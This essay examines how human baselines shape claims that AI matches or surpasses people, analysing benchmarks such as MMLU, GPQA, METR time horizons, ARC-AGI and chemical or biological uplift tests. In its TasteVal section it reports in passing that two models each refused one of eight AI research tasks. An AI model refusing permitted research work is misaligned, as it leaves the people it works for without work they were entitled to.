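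To cover that case, Chen and colleagues need examples of people who lack a common ability and are still plainly intelligent. They cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, to show that intelligence doesn't require motor skills. David Duffy, a reader commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, suggests a closer parallel. He compares language models' failure to recall past conversations to Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and doesn't think such a deficit rules out general intelligence. These examples show that a mind can lack something important and still be generally intelligent. They are less helpful for judging a system that is weak in several common abilities at once, and in 2025 GPT-5 scored 4 or less out of 10 on five of the ten abilities.

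### What the critics attack

Most of the critics leave the third premise alone and go after the others.

Several critics think the definition in the first premise is unclear or shifts during the argument. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, notes that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then reject a demand for bodily skills as biased towards humans. If controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks that humans do, a system that can't do it falls short of their own definition to that extent. The word "almost" allows some exceptions, but they would need to explain which tasks a machine can skip. Will Conner has a similar complaint about agency. He argues that it is at least plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations, and that the article's reply that intelligence doesn't need autonomy is too quick.

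*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects to asking whether AI has reached human-level intelligence, because such intelligence is "a complicated grab bag of abilities" and the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that machines approach and then pass humans along a single line. They expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. If they are right, a profile like Google DeepMind's makes sense, and a single verdict on whether AI is "human-level" loses information.

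Kenny Easwaran, also at Daily Nous, focuses on the second premise, that humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues think the computing pioneer Alan Turing would have agreed with it. Easwaran isn't convinced, because Turing's idea of a universal machine was about computation, and it isn't clear that he would have applied it to intelligence. But rejecting this premise wouldn't support the view that people are ahead of machines, because if people don't have general intelligence either, lacking it doesn't put a machine below human level.

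The fourth premise gets the most serious opposition. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) separates what it would be for a machine to have intelligence from how we could find out that it does. Behaviour might be good evidence of intelligence without constituting it.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues from this gap in his comments at Daily Nous. A gigantic look-up table with a stored reply to every possible message could pass any typed test, and nobody would call it intelligent. He accepts that such a table is physically impossible, but thinks it proves that the right outputs alone aren't enough. He also denies that it is biased to ask more of machines. When a person answers well, we know that a human brain produced the answer, presumably in much the same way as our own would. We don't know that about a computer. Similarly, a quick look is enough to identify fruit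 in a grocery store, but it wouldn't be if we knew that people had spent years making convincing imitations. This argument seriously weakens the fourth premise, because it gives a reason to demand more evidence from a machine than from an ordinary person with the same score, even if one thinks, unlike Maudlin, that enough varied behaviour could eventually show that a machine is intelligent.

Vannacci (2026) makes a similar argument in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, but he asks for too much. He says we know that language models work by statistical optimization of token prediction (roughly, guessing the next piece of text), and that this explains their behaviour without any need for understanding. To establish general intelligence, he wants evidence that the known mechanism can't fully account for what the system does. It's hard to see how any machine could meet this standard,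 since a machine's behaviour always comes from its mechanism. And if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, the same reasoning would seem to show that people don't understand anything either. Leon Bergen, one of the four researchers, also disputes how much we know, saying in Johnson's article that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested a similar argument, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The argument held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on levels of capability, human psychological testing or the ability to learn new skills, and the economic definitions could not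 settle the question without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions himself, and he says that others need to repeat the exercise, but the result fits the published replies. People who agree about what the models can do may disagree about whether outperforming an educated adult on many tasks is enough to count as AGI.

### When beating the average means little

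On specialised subjects the average person can be so easy to beat that we learn almost nothing from the comparison. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine and law. People without special training, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, scored 34.5%. Guessing would score 25%, because each question has four options. The researchers estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%.

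The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, so by one human baseline, a language model already outperformed ordinary people on a broad test of academic knowledge in 2020. The same paper describes the model's performance as close to random guessing in several subjects and below expert level in all 57.

Correcting for guessing makes the human baseline look even weaker. If someone knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. The crowd workers' score of 34.5% therefore corresponds to knowing about 13% of the answers, GPT-3's score to 25%, and the expert figure to 86%. This is only a rough model, because people can often rule out a wrong option. The crowd workers' score mainly reflects the fact that most people haven't studied most of these subjects.

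The expert figure of 89.8% is an estimate. Where possible, Hendrycks and colleagues used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile of the real exam, such as 87% for the US medical licensing questions. Where they had no such score, they made "an educated guess". The average combines estimates for different specialists, such as doctors, lawyers and physicists, so probably no single person could score 89.8% on the whole test. Anyone who uses these two figures as the human range on MMLU is comparing the measured score of a group of untrained people with an estimated score for many specialists combined.

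### Crowd workers standing in for the average person

Crowd workers have often supplied the human baseline even on tasks that need no special training. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Simone Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines how researchers obtained such baselines. The systems are now old, but the critique shows that "human performance" on a leaderboard may have little to do with how an average person performs.

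One of their main cases was SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks on which the human baseline had fallen to eighth place. For six of the tasks, the benchmark's creators gave workers a short training round, kept only those who scored at or above the median, and took the majority vote of five workers on each question. Such a vote will usually be more accurate than the average voter, and these voters already came from the better half of the applicants. On another task, the creators averaged individual scores. The leaderboard showed both kinds of figure as human performance.

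The humans also answered far fewer questions than the machines. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, people answered 100 questions and the machines answered all 3,245. People scored 89.0%, and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%. With only 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the machine's lead could easily have been due to chance.

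Other faults made the humans look worse than they were. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and was sometimes unreported. On MultiRC, a reading task with unreported pay, people got 18.2% of the answers wrong. The critique suggests that pay could be to blame, but the answer key also had problems. For one question, it marked "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as wrong.

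Tedeschi and colleagues also gave 25 people at a language technology conference six questions from a task about word meanings. On three of the six, most people disagreed with the official answer. For example, the official answer was that "fall" has the same meaning in "fall asleep" and "fell to pieces", but 17 of the 24 people who answered said it doesn't. Six questions are too few to estimate how often the official answers are wrong, but a person could clearly lose points on this test for correct answers.

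Selecting good workers and pooling their votes raises a human baseline, while low pay and faulty answer keys lower it. The final number doesn't show which effect was larger. The critique recommends training and paying people properly, describing who they were, and publishing each person's answers. Anyone could then calculate the mean, the best score or the result of a vote, instead of relying on the measure the benchmark's creators chose.

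### What the average person is good for

The average person is most useful as a standard on tasks that nearly every adult can do. Hendrycks and colleagues note that many tests of common sense cover abilities that almost every child has. A machine that scores below average on these tests has a gap its users should know about, however well it does on olympiad problems. Beating the average is less impressive, because most people already score near the top.

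The average person is also the right comparison when the alternative to the machine is an ordinary person. Someone who wants help understanding a letter from the tax office would otherwise read it alone, so a system that understands such letters better than most adults could help. How much it helps depends more on the reader's own ability than on the national average, so a tax accountant would gain much less.

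## The expert as the standard

Most people can't read an X-ray or find the flaw in a laboratory procedure, so for such work it makes more sense to compare a machine with the people who do it professionally. This standard is higher, but how much higher depends on who counts as an expert and which expert the machine has to match.

### The Levels of AGI

In 2023, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the Levels of AGI, a scale that rates AI systems mainly by the share of skilled people they outperform.

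| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None (a calculator, for example) |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human |

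The scale treats breadth separately. A chess program can be superhuman at its one task, but a general system is rated at a level only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't give a figure for "most", but they expect it to be a very high percentage, probably not 100%. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and similar models as Emerging AGI, because the models were competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks.

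The percentiles count only adults who have the relevant skill, which for writing English means those who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the median much harder to reach when a skill is rare. Suppose a share *s* of adults have a skill, and all of them outperform everyone who lacks it. A machine that beats a share *p* of the skilled adults also beats all the unskilled ones, so it beats 1 − *s*(1 − *p*) of all adults.

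| Share of adults with the skill | The median skilled adult beats | The 90th-percentile skilled adult beats |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% of all adults | 91% |
| 10% | 95% | 99% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

"Competent" is therefore close to average for a skill that nearly everyone has. For a skill that one adult in a hundred has, it is above the 99th percentile of the general population. Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, compares systems with a representative sample of adults with secondary education, so a system at that sample's median may be far below Competent on a specialised task.

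Other researchers have changed the scale's reference population. Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, define the levels by the share of "people" that a system outperforms. Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, make the scale stricter by equating skilled adults with human experts. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 adults write fluent English, and that 20 of them are professional writers who outperform everyone else. If a machine is at the 90th percentile of all the adults, 100 people write better than it does. That number falls to 90 if the machine is at the 90th percentile of the fluent adults, and to two if it is at the 90th percentile of the professionals.

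Even Morris and colleagues don't always follow their own rule of comparing a system with people who have the relevant skill. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but most people can't draw well. DALL-E 2 sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, so it might not have reached the median of trained illustrators.

### Outperforming humans at work

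OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This definition picks out the tasks by their economic value but doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform. The Levels of AGI, by contrast, specify the people and leave the list of tasks open.

The natural reading of "humans" in OpenAI's definition is the workers who do each job. It can't sensibly mean average adults. Most adults would be hopeless at most specialised jobs, so a system could outperform them at nearly all paid work and still be worse than the people employers hire. But the definition doesn't specify which workers. Morris and colleagues match it to their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. That seems higher than the wording requires, because an employer who replaces a worker usually replaces a fairly ordinary one, and a system slightly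 above the median already outperforms more than half the people in the job. The 99th percentile is about right, though, if "outperform humans" means outperforming practically all of them.

"Most" is also ambiguous. A system might outperform workers in jobs that account for 60% of wages but only 40% of working hours. The phrase "economically valuable" suggests measuring by wages, though the charter doesn't say so.

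Morris and colleagues have two other objections to a test based on economic value. Some abilities that we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined market value. The test also seems to require companies to use the system, which laws or public opinion might prevent even if the system could do the job. Morris and colleagues would rather judge a system by what it can do.

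OpenAI has not settled these questions since. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not define AGI.

### Two groups of experts on one test

GPQA, a science test, shows how much "expert level" can vary even on an agreed set of questions. Specialists wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so that a web search would not give away the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the original human scores. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled non-experts got 34%, even though they could use the web and spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question.

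AI developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a harder 198-question subset of GPQA. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* lists three human baselines for it.

| Group | Who they were | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Had or were studying for a PhD in the question's field | 81.2% |
| Experts recruited by OpenAI | Had a PhD | 69.7% |
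| Skilled non-experts | Had or were studying for a PhD in another field | 21.9% |

Oddly, the experts who had all finished their PhDs did worse. The way the test's creators chose the questions probably explains part of this. According to Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, Diamond contains questions that the expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. (There must have been exceptions, because the validators scored below 100%.) The validators' answers therefore helped decide which questions went into the test, and questions they had guessed correctly were more likely to stay in. OpenAI's experts took the test after the questions had been chosen, so they didn't have this advantage.

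The same rule lowered the non-experts' score. Suppose each non-expert had a 34% chance of getting any question right. All three would miss a question 29% of the time, and exactly one would get it right 44% of the time. If only those questions stayed in the test, the non-experts' average score would be 0.44 ÷ (0.29 + 0.44) ÷ 3, or about 20%. The reported figure is 21.9%, so selection alone could account for nearly all of the drop from 34%. Selection also explains why educated people with web access scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

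The two expert baselines lead to opposite conclusions about OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which introduced o1 in 2024, described it as the first model to surpass human experts on Diamond. The model's score of about 77% was higher than that of the experts OpenAI recruited but lower than that of the original experts. OpenAI cautioned that the result didn't make o1 more capable than a person with a PhD in every respect.

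Later models have made the choice of baseline less important. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA, against an expert baseline of 70%. *All evaluations*, Artificial Analysis' guide to AI tests, gives the 65% and 34% figures for Diamond, although they are for the full set of questions. Someone looking up the expert level on Diamond could therefore find 65%, 70% or 81%. GPT-5.2 is above all three, but the date on which AI "passed the experts" depends on the figure used.

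The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to reduce this dependence on any one test by placing groups of people on the same capability scale as AI models. It estimates that the best models overtook domain experts on technical and scientific benchmarks in May 2025. The estimate is less robust than it seems, because the experts' position on that scale rests on three scores. Two are the GPQA figures above, and the third is the 89.8% for MMLU, which was partly an educated guess by the test's creators.

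A reader objected that the claim is in some sense obviously untrue, because domain experts are still employable. The Lab replied that the claim covers only accuracy on closed-ended test questions, which lack the ambiguity and long stretches of work that make up much of a real job.

### Experts outside their specialty

A specialist's knowledge is also much narrower than a job title suggests. A physicist with a PhD may be at undergraduate level in the parts of physics far from their research, and someone who has just finished a physics degree might do badly on a second-year exam without revising. Specialists also forget parts of their own specialty. Neurologists often forget nerves that rarely matter in the clinic.

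A broad test can therefore make experts look weak. A physicist who would score 90% in their own subfield and 50% in every other would score 54% on a test spread evenly over ten subfields. Ten such physicists, one from each subfield, would score 90% if each answered only the questions in their own. Both figures fairly describe "expert physicists", and a machine that scored 70% would beat the first but fall short of the second. The 54% is the appropriate standard if the machine is to replace a single physicist who has to answer whatever comes up, while the 90% is appropriate if people can take each question to the right specialist.

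### Measuring tasks in expert time

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses experts to measure how long a task is. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. If a task takes people a time *t*, they model the AI's chance of success as

1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*))),

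where *β* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a four-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take these people four hours. The AI may take much less time itself.

The human testers worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and had about five years of relevant experience on average. They knew the field but not the particular code or problem. On a small set of jobs from METR's own codebase, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At that ratio, a task that METR rates at four hours would take someone who knew the code between 13 and 48 minutes. For a company thinking of giving a model the work of its own long-serving engineers, a four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean half a day of their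 work.

The testers also failed often, succeeding in only 286 of 558 attempts on the longer tasks. Some who failed presumably gave up on work they could have finished, but a success rate of about half is still well below what people usually expect of an expert.

METR generally set a task's length to the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Suppose five experts attempt a task. Three succeed, in two, four and eight hours, and the other two give up after eight hours each. METR would rate this as a four-hour task, because (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4. But the five experts spent 30 hours in total, or ten hours per success.

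Leaving out the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert, because the quicker and more capable people are more likely to finish. This understates the models' horizons, whereas using people unfamiliar with the work overstates them compared with experienced staff. The two effects needn't cancel out. It also means that a model which succeeds half the time at its horizon isn't necessarily less reliable than the testers were, since on many of the longer tasks they failed about as often. (These figures describe the 2025 tasks, which METR has since revised.)

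### Expert and non-expert doctors

Medicine has enough published comparisons to separate experts from other professionals. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians*, pooled 83 studies published between 2018 and mid-2024. The AI models made the right diagnosis 52.1% of the time on average. The researchers compared them with physicians as a whole, and with experts and non-experts separately.

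| AI compared with | Physicians' lead (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All physicians | 9.9 | −2.3 to 22.0 |
| Non-expert physicians | 0.6 | −14.5 to 15.7 |
| Expert physicians | 15.8 | 4.4 to 27.1 |

Reporting only the first row, which shows no significant difference between AI and doctors, would hide the experts' clear lead. Experts are the only group whose interval excludes zero. For non-experts, the estimated gap is tiny, but the interval is so wide that the models could have been well ahead of these doctors or well behind them.

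The researchers rated about three quarters of the studies as having a high risk of bias, and the models are now old, so the 15.8-point figure is a poor guide to current systems. Separating expert doctors from non-experts still matters with newer models, because a mixed group's average depends on how many of its members are experts.

### Dangerous knowledge

AI developers test whether their models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They use an expert baseline to compare the model's knowledge with that of people trained in the field. They use a novice baseline to measure "uplift", which is how much further an untrained person gets with the model than without it. Researchers usually measure uplift by giving some novices the model and others only ordinary tools such as internet search.

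Suppose novices with internet access score 20% on a test, experts score 60% and the model scores 50%. The model is below expert level, but if novices score 45% with its help, it has closed more than half the gap between them and the experts. Conversely, a model might beat experts on written questions and still be of little help to a novice who lacks the practical skill to carry out its advice.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) suggest in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that a score below the experts' can serve as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. This is reasonable if the worry is that the model could replace a top specialist. It is less reassuring if the worry is about novices, because the relevant threshold would then be the score of the least skilled person who could do the task, which may be well below the median expert's.

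These distinctions are useful only if developers say whom they tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for such tests, accepts that expert performance is often the most informative comparison, but warns that "expert" leaves a lot of room for interpretation and may cover expertise that has little to do with the threat. A developer that uses a human baseline should disclose:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them, with the exact field of anyone it calls an expert
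- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between their test and the model's, such as people answering only questions in their own field
- how much time they had and how much they used, what tools they could use, and what motivated them to do well

People score badly when they are hurried or unmotivated, and experts do worse without their usual tools. Comparing a model with people tested under these conditions makes it look more dangerous than it is. A developer that has no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. If it compares the model only with other models and they all improve together, each new one can look unremarkable while the whole group becomes more capable of causing harm.

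Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved but not how worrying its performance was. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources and found that Gemini outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

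In one of those comparisons, a virology test, the experts had to find every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one. This can make a big difference to scores. On an early version of the test, OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one option. When they had to find all the correct ones, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The comparison therefore probably overstates how well Gemini did against the experts, but it is still more informative than comparing Gemini only with its older models.

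### When to use an expert standard

An expert standard suits decisions about handing a professional's work to a machine. As with Ng's medical images, the useful comparison is with whoever would otherwise do the work. Where there is no radiologist, a system that performs worse than the experts could still help if it does better than the nurse who reads the images now.

The median expert is a sensible standard when a system would do routine work in place of a typical professional. For difficult cases that a doctor would refer to a leading specialist, the 90th percentile of experts is closer to what the patient would otherwise get. Medical licensing sets a lower standard than either, since it certifies only that a doctor is good enough to practise, and about half of licensed doctors are below the median of their profession. A regulator that required an AI system to match the median doctor would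 be asking more of it than of doctors, and though there may be good reasons to do so, the regulator would have to give them.

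## The best human, the team and the composite human

A machine that outperforms the median expert may still lose to the best one. Researchers who want to call it superhuman have to compare it with the highest human score, and that score depends heavily on how many people they test.

### The best of how many?

Suppose scores on a test are normally distributed, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, so that about two thirds of people score between 50 and 70. If a share *F* of the population scores below a given mark, the chance that *n* randomly chosen people all score below it is *F*ⁿ. The chance that ten people all score below the 90th percentile is 35%, while for a hundred people it is almost zero.

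| People tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score on this test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 72 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 75 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 85 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 92 |

A machine that scored 80 would probably beat the best of ten people and lose to the best of 100. A developer could therefore make the same machine look superhuman by testing fewer people. Google DeepMind's framework avoids this by using the 99th percentile. The table applies only to people chosen at random, though. Testing ten grandmasters would tell us much more about the best human chess player than testing a thousand passers-by.

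The top scorer in a study also tends to be someone who had a good day. Suppose each score is the sum of a person's true level, meaning their average over many attempts, and luck on the day. If true levels have a standard deviation of 8 and luck has one of 6, scores have a standard deviation of 10, because 8² + 6² = 10². A hundred people take the test, and the best of them scores 85, 25 points above the mean. Luck accounts for 36% of the variance in scores, so on average it accounts for 36% of that lead, or 9 points. The best guess for the same person's score on a second attempt is therefore 76. Statisticians call this expected drop regression to the mean.

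A machine that scores 80 every time would fall short of the best human score in the study, but in a rematch it would beat the person who set that score about 70% of the time. The highest true level among the hundred people would be about 80, and the top scorer often isn't the person who has it.

Researchers can correct for luck in the highest human scores by testing the top scorers again and using only the second result. Luck also raises a model's reported score when a developer runs the model ten times and reports the best run.

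### Atari: from beginners to world records

Some of the best-known claims of superhuman performance in the 2010s came from programs that learned to play Atari video games by trial and error. Researchers usually reported a "human-normalized" score,

(machine's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score),

so that 0% meant playing at random and 100% meant matching the human baseline. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, pointed out that the usual baseline was close to a beginner's score. They replaced it with world records, which they found for 58 of the 61 games they studied.

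On the usual scale, where the beginner is at 100%, the median world record was about 4,400%. Rainbow, then a leading program, had a median of 200% on that scale but only 4.2% when measured against the world records, and it beat the record in only two games.

Both figures can be right. If a random player scores 100 points in a game, a beginner 1,100 and the record holder 44,100, then a program that scores 2,100 beats the random player by twice the beginner's margin, but by less than 5% of the record holder's.

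Time limits explain little of the gap. The record holders had played for hours, whereas researchers usually stopped the programs after 30 minutes. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, its median score was 2.6% of the record with the 30-minute limit and 2.8% without it. Rainbow did beat the record in three games without the limit, compared with one game with it.

A world record is also the best of every attempt anyone has made, and Toromanoff and colleagues compared it with the program's average over 100 games. The record holder's average would have been a fairer comparison. Still, luck can't plausibly account for most of a gap that large, and they were right that beating a beginner doesn't justify the word "superhuman", though it was impressive for a system that learned from the screen.

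### Five detectives

Much newer claims can rest on very few people. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapts a detective board game into a reasoning test. Players read the introduction to a case, visit locations to collect clues, and answer the case's questions again after every visit. Each answer earns 0 to 3 points, and the overall score rewards solving the case early as well as correctly. Models are unlikely to have seen the solutions in training because the game is sold commercially and its texts aren't distributed online.

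Five computer science undergraduates at University College London played 11 cases with a total of 37 questions. They scored 0.89, 1.29, 1.55, 1.61 and 1.80, with a mean of 1.43. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 2.14 and GPT-5 scored 2.10, both higher than any of the students.

But "every human" was five students. If scores among such students are normally distributed, the best player was at about the 88th percentile, roughly where the best of five people should be. About 120 of 1,000 similar students would do better. Leelawat and Griffin put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile, with a 95% confidence interval from 86 to 100, so between almost none and 140 of those 1,000 students might beat it.

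The researchers deserve credit for giving the interval, because "better than all the human players" would have sounded far stronger. The percentile depends on assuming that scores are normally distributed, since no student scored anywhere near GPT-5. It also compares GPT-5 only with computer science students at a leading university who answered an advertisement about detective cases. GPT-5 would probably be at a higher percentile of the general public, and we can't tell from this study how it would do against people who solve such puzzles competitively.

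### The best attempt at each task

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, deliberately use a human maximum. They measure one part of "research taste", the ability to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The test has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting data to train a language model. The person or model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a separate AI system, the same for everyone, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one high-end chip.

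Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. A model's "compute multiplier" measures how efficiently it uses the chip compared with this baseline. If the baseline takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2.

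| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 |

All four models are ahead of the best human attempts, but only for Opus 5.5 does the interval exclude a tie. (Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused one of the eight tasks, and leaving that task out for everyone barely changes their results.)

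With an average of three experts per task, the baseline is lower than "the best human" suggests. If performance is normally distributed, the best of three people is expected to be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, near the 80th percentile, and the best of two is nearer the 70th. If Jaffe and Sherburn had recruited 100 experts per task, the baseline would presumably have been much higher and the multipliers lower.

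On the other hand, they averaged each model's multiplier over six attempts per task but counted only the humans' best attempt, which favours the humans. So does the higher spending on each human attempt. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary, while one by Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the price of one expert attempt, a laboratory could run the model 32 times and keep the best result. A company choosing between the two would care about that, but comparing one expert attempt with the best of 32 model attempts is less informative about how good a single attempt is.

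TasteVal's baseline also isn't a single person. The winning attempts on the eight tasks presumably came from different people, each working in their own area. Even within a task, the baseline can combine several people, because Jaffe and Sherburn use the least computing time in which any expert reached each score. Suppose one expert gets halfway to the final score in 5 hours but never reaches it, while another gets halfway in 15 hours and finishes in 40. The baseline is then halfway after 5 hours and finished after 40, though neither expert did both.

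### Committees and composite humans

A composite human is an imaginary person who does each task as well as the real person who did it best. A committee is several real people who work together or whose answers are pooled by vote. The two can perform very differently.

If a lawyer, a doctor and a mathematician take a test with equal numbers of questions from their three fields, and each gets 90% right in their own field and 30% in the others, each scores 50% overall. The composite human scores 90%, because it always uses the specialist's answers. As a committee, the three could match this by passing each question to the specialist. But if they accepted an answer only when at least two of them gave it, the two non-specialists would often outvote the specialist. Assuming independent errors, this committee would score at most 47%, slightly worse than any member alone.

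A composite human can also score highly when none of the people in it knows anything. If ten people guess at random on a test with four options per question, each should score about 25%, but at least one of them will be right on about 94% of the questions, and at least two on about 76%. The composite benefits from luck on every question separately, so luck raises its score much more than it raises the top individual's. The effect is smaller when people have to produce their own answers, as they did for TasteVal, because blind guesses then rarely succeed.

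Leelawat and Griffin made a composite of people and models by averaging the highest score that any player or model achieved on each question. The composite scored 2.45, compared with 1.80 for the best student and 2.14 for the best model. They used 2.45 only as a lower bound on the best achievable score and didn't call it a human level. This is a sensible use of a composite, because a player or model did achieve each of the scores in it.

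### Can a standard that nobody meets be human-level?

If human-level performance means what a person can do, the composite human is too high a standard. The most learned person alive would fail it in almost every subject. A machine could be more capable than any individual in history and still fall short if a single specialist did better on one task.

However, a strict claim of general superhuman performance requires a system to beat the composite of everyone alive. To reach the top of the Levels of AGI, it has to beat the best chemist at chemistry, the best translator at translation, and so on across most cognitive tasks.

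The composite is also useful when a machine competes with an institution. When a patient has an unusual disease, a large hospital can send the scan to a radiologist and the biopsy to a pathologist, so no one doctor has to know all of medicine. Companies, universities and intelligence agencies divide their work similarly. Showing that a machine beats any one employee is therefore weak evidence that it could replace a hospital or outmanoeuvre a government.

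Real institutions are worse than the composite human in that they send questions to the wrong person, lose information when work changes hands, and usually can't tell beforehand who will do best. But their members also check one another's work and take on projects too large for anyone to finish alone, which can make them better. A fair comparison would give a real team and the machine the same project, with similar budgets and deadlines.

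Calling the composite "human-level" is likely to confuse readers, because most people will imagine a single person. It would be clearer to say that a machine matches the best person tested on each task, and to state how many people that was.

### ARC-AGI: what does 100% mean?

The ARC-AGI tests show how easily a composite human can be mistaken for an ordinary person. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019 to measure how efficiently people and machines learn something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests and publishes a leaderboard.

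For a while, the ARC-AGI leaderboard gave humans 98% on version 1 and 100% on version 2. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that these figures measured quite different things.

| Version and set of puzzles | What the figure measures | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, public evaluation | Average crowd worker | 64% |
| 1, public evaluation | Puzzles that at least one of ten workers solved | 99% |
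| 1, private evaluation | Better of two testers | 98% |
| 1, private evaluation | Puzzles that at least one of the two testers solved | 100% |
| 2, semi-private evaluation | Average participant | About 53% or lower |
| 2, all puzzles | Puzzles that at least two participants solved | 100% |

The leaderboard labelled the 98% as a "human panel" score, but one tester achieved it alone. The other tester scored 97% alone, and together they solved everything.

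The 100% for version 2 wasn't any one person's score. An average of nine or ten people attempted each puzzle, and the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved in two attempts or fewer. (On puzzles with several parts, solving one part was enough.) The figure had to be 100% because the organisers had removed every puzzle that would have lowered it.

The post estimates the average person's score from the number of people who solved each puzzle. On the 120 puzzles used to score AI models, about 4.8 out of nine or ten people solved each one on average, or roughly 53% or less. Other published averages for version 2 are higher, at 60% and 75%. The 75% seems to come mostly from easier public puzzles, and it isn't clear which puzzles the 60% covers.

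When people solve about 50% of the puzzles on average, nearly every puzzle can still have at least two solvers. If ten people each have an even chance of solving a puzzle, at least two will succeed 99% of the time. Even if each has only a 30% chance, at least two will succeed 85% of the time.

The rule also lets through some puzzles that few people can solve. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle and nine random people try it, two or more will solve it 26% of the time. More than 300 of the puzzles the organisers designed for version 2 failed the test, so others probably passed by luck.

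These distinctions affected whether real models counted as human-level. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on version 2, about level with the average participant, and Google's Gemini Deep Think later reached 85%. Compared with the listed 100%, both would have seemed well below human level.

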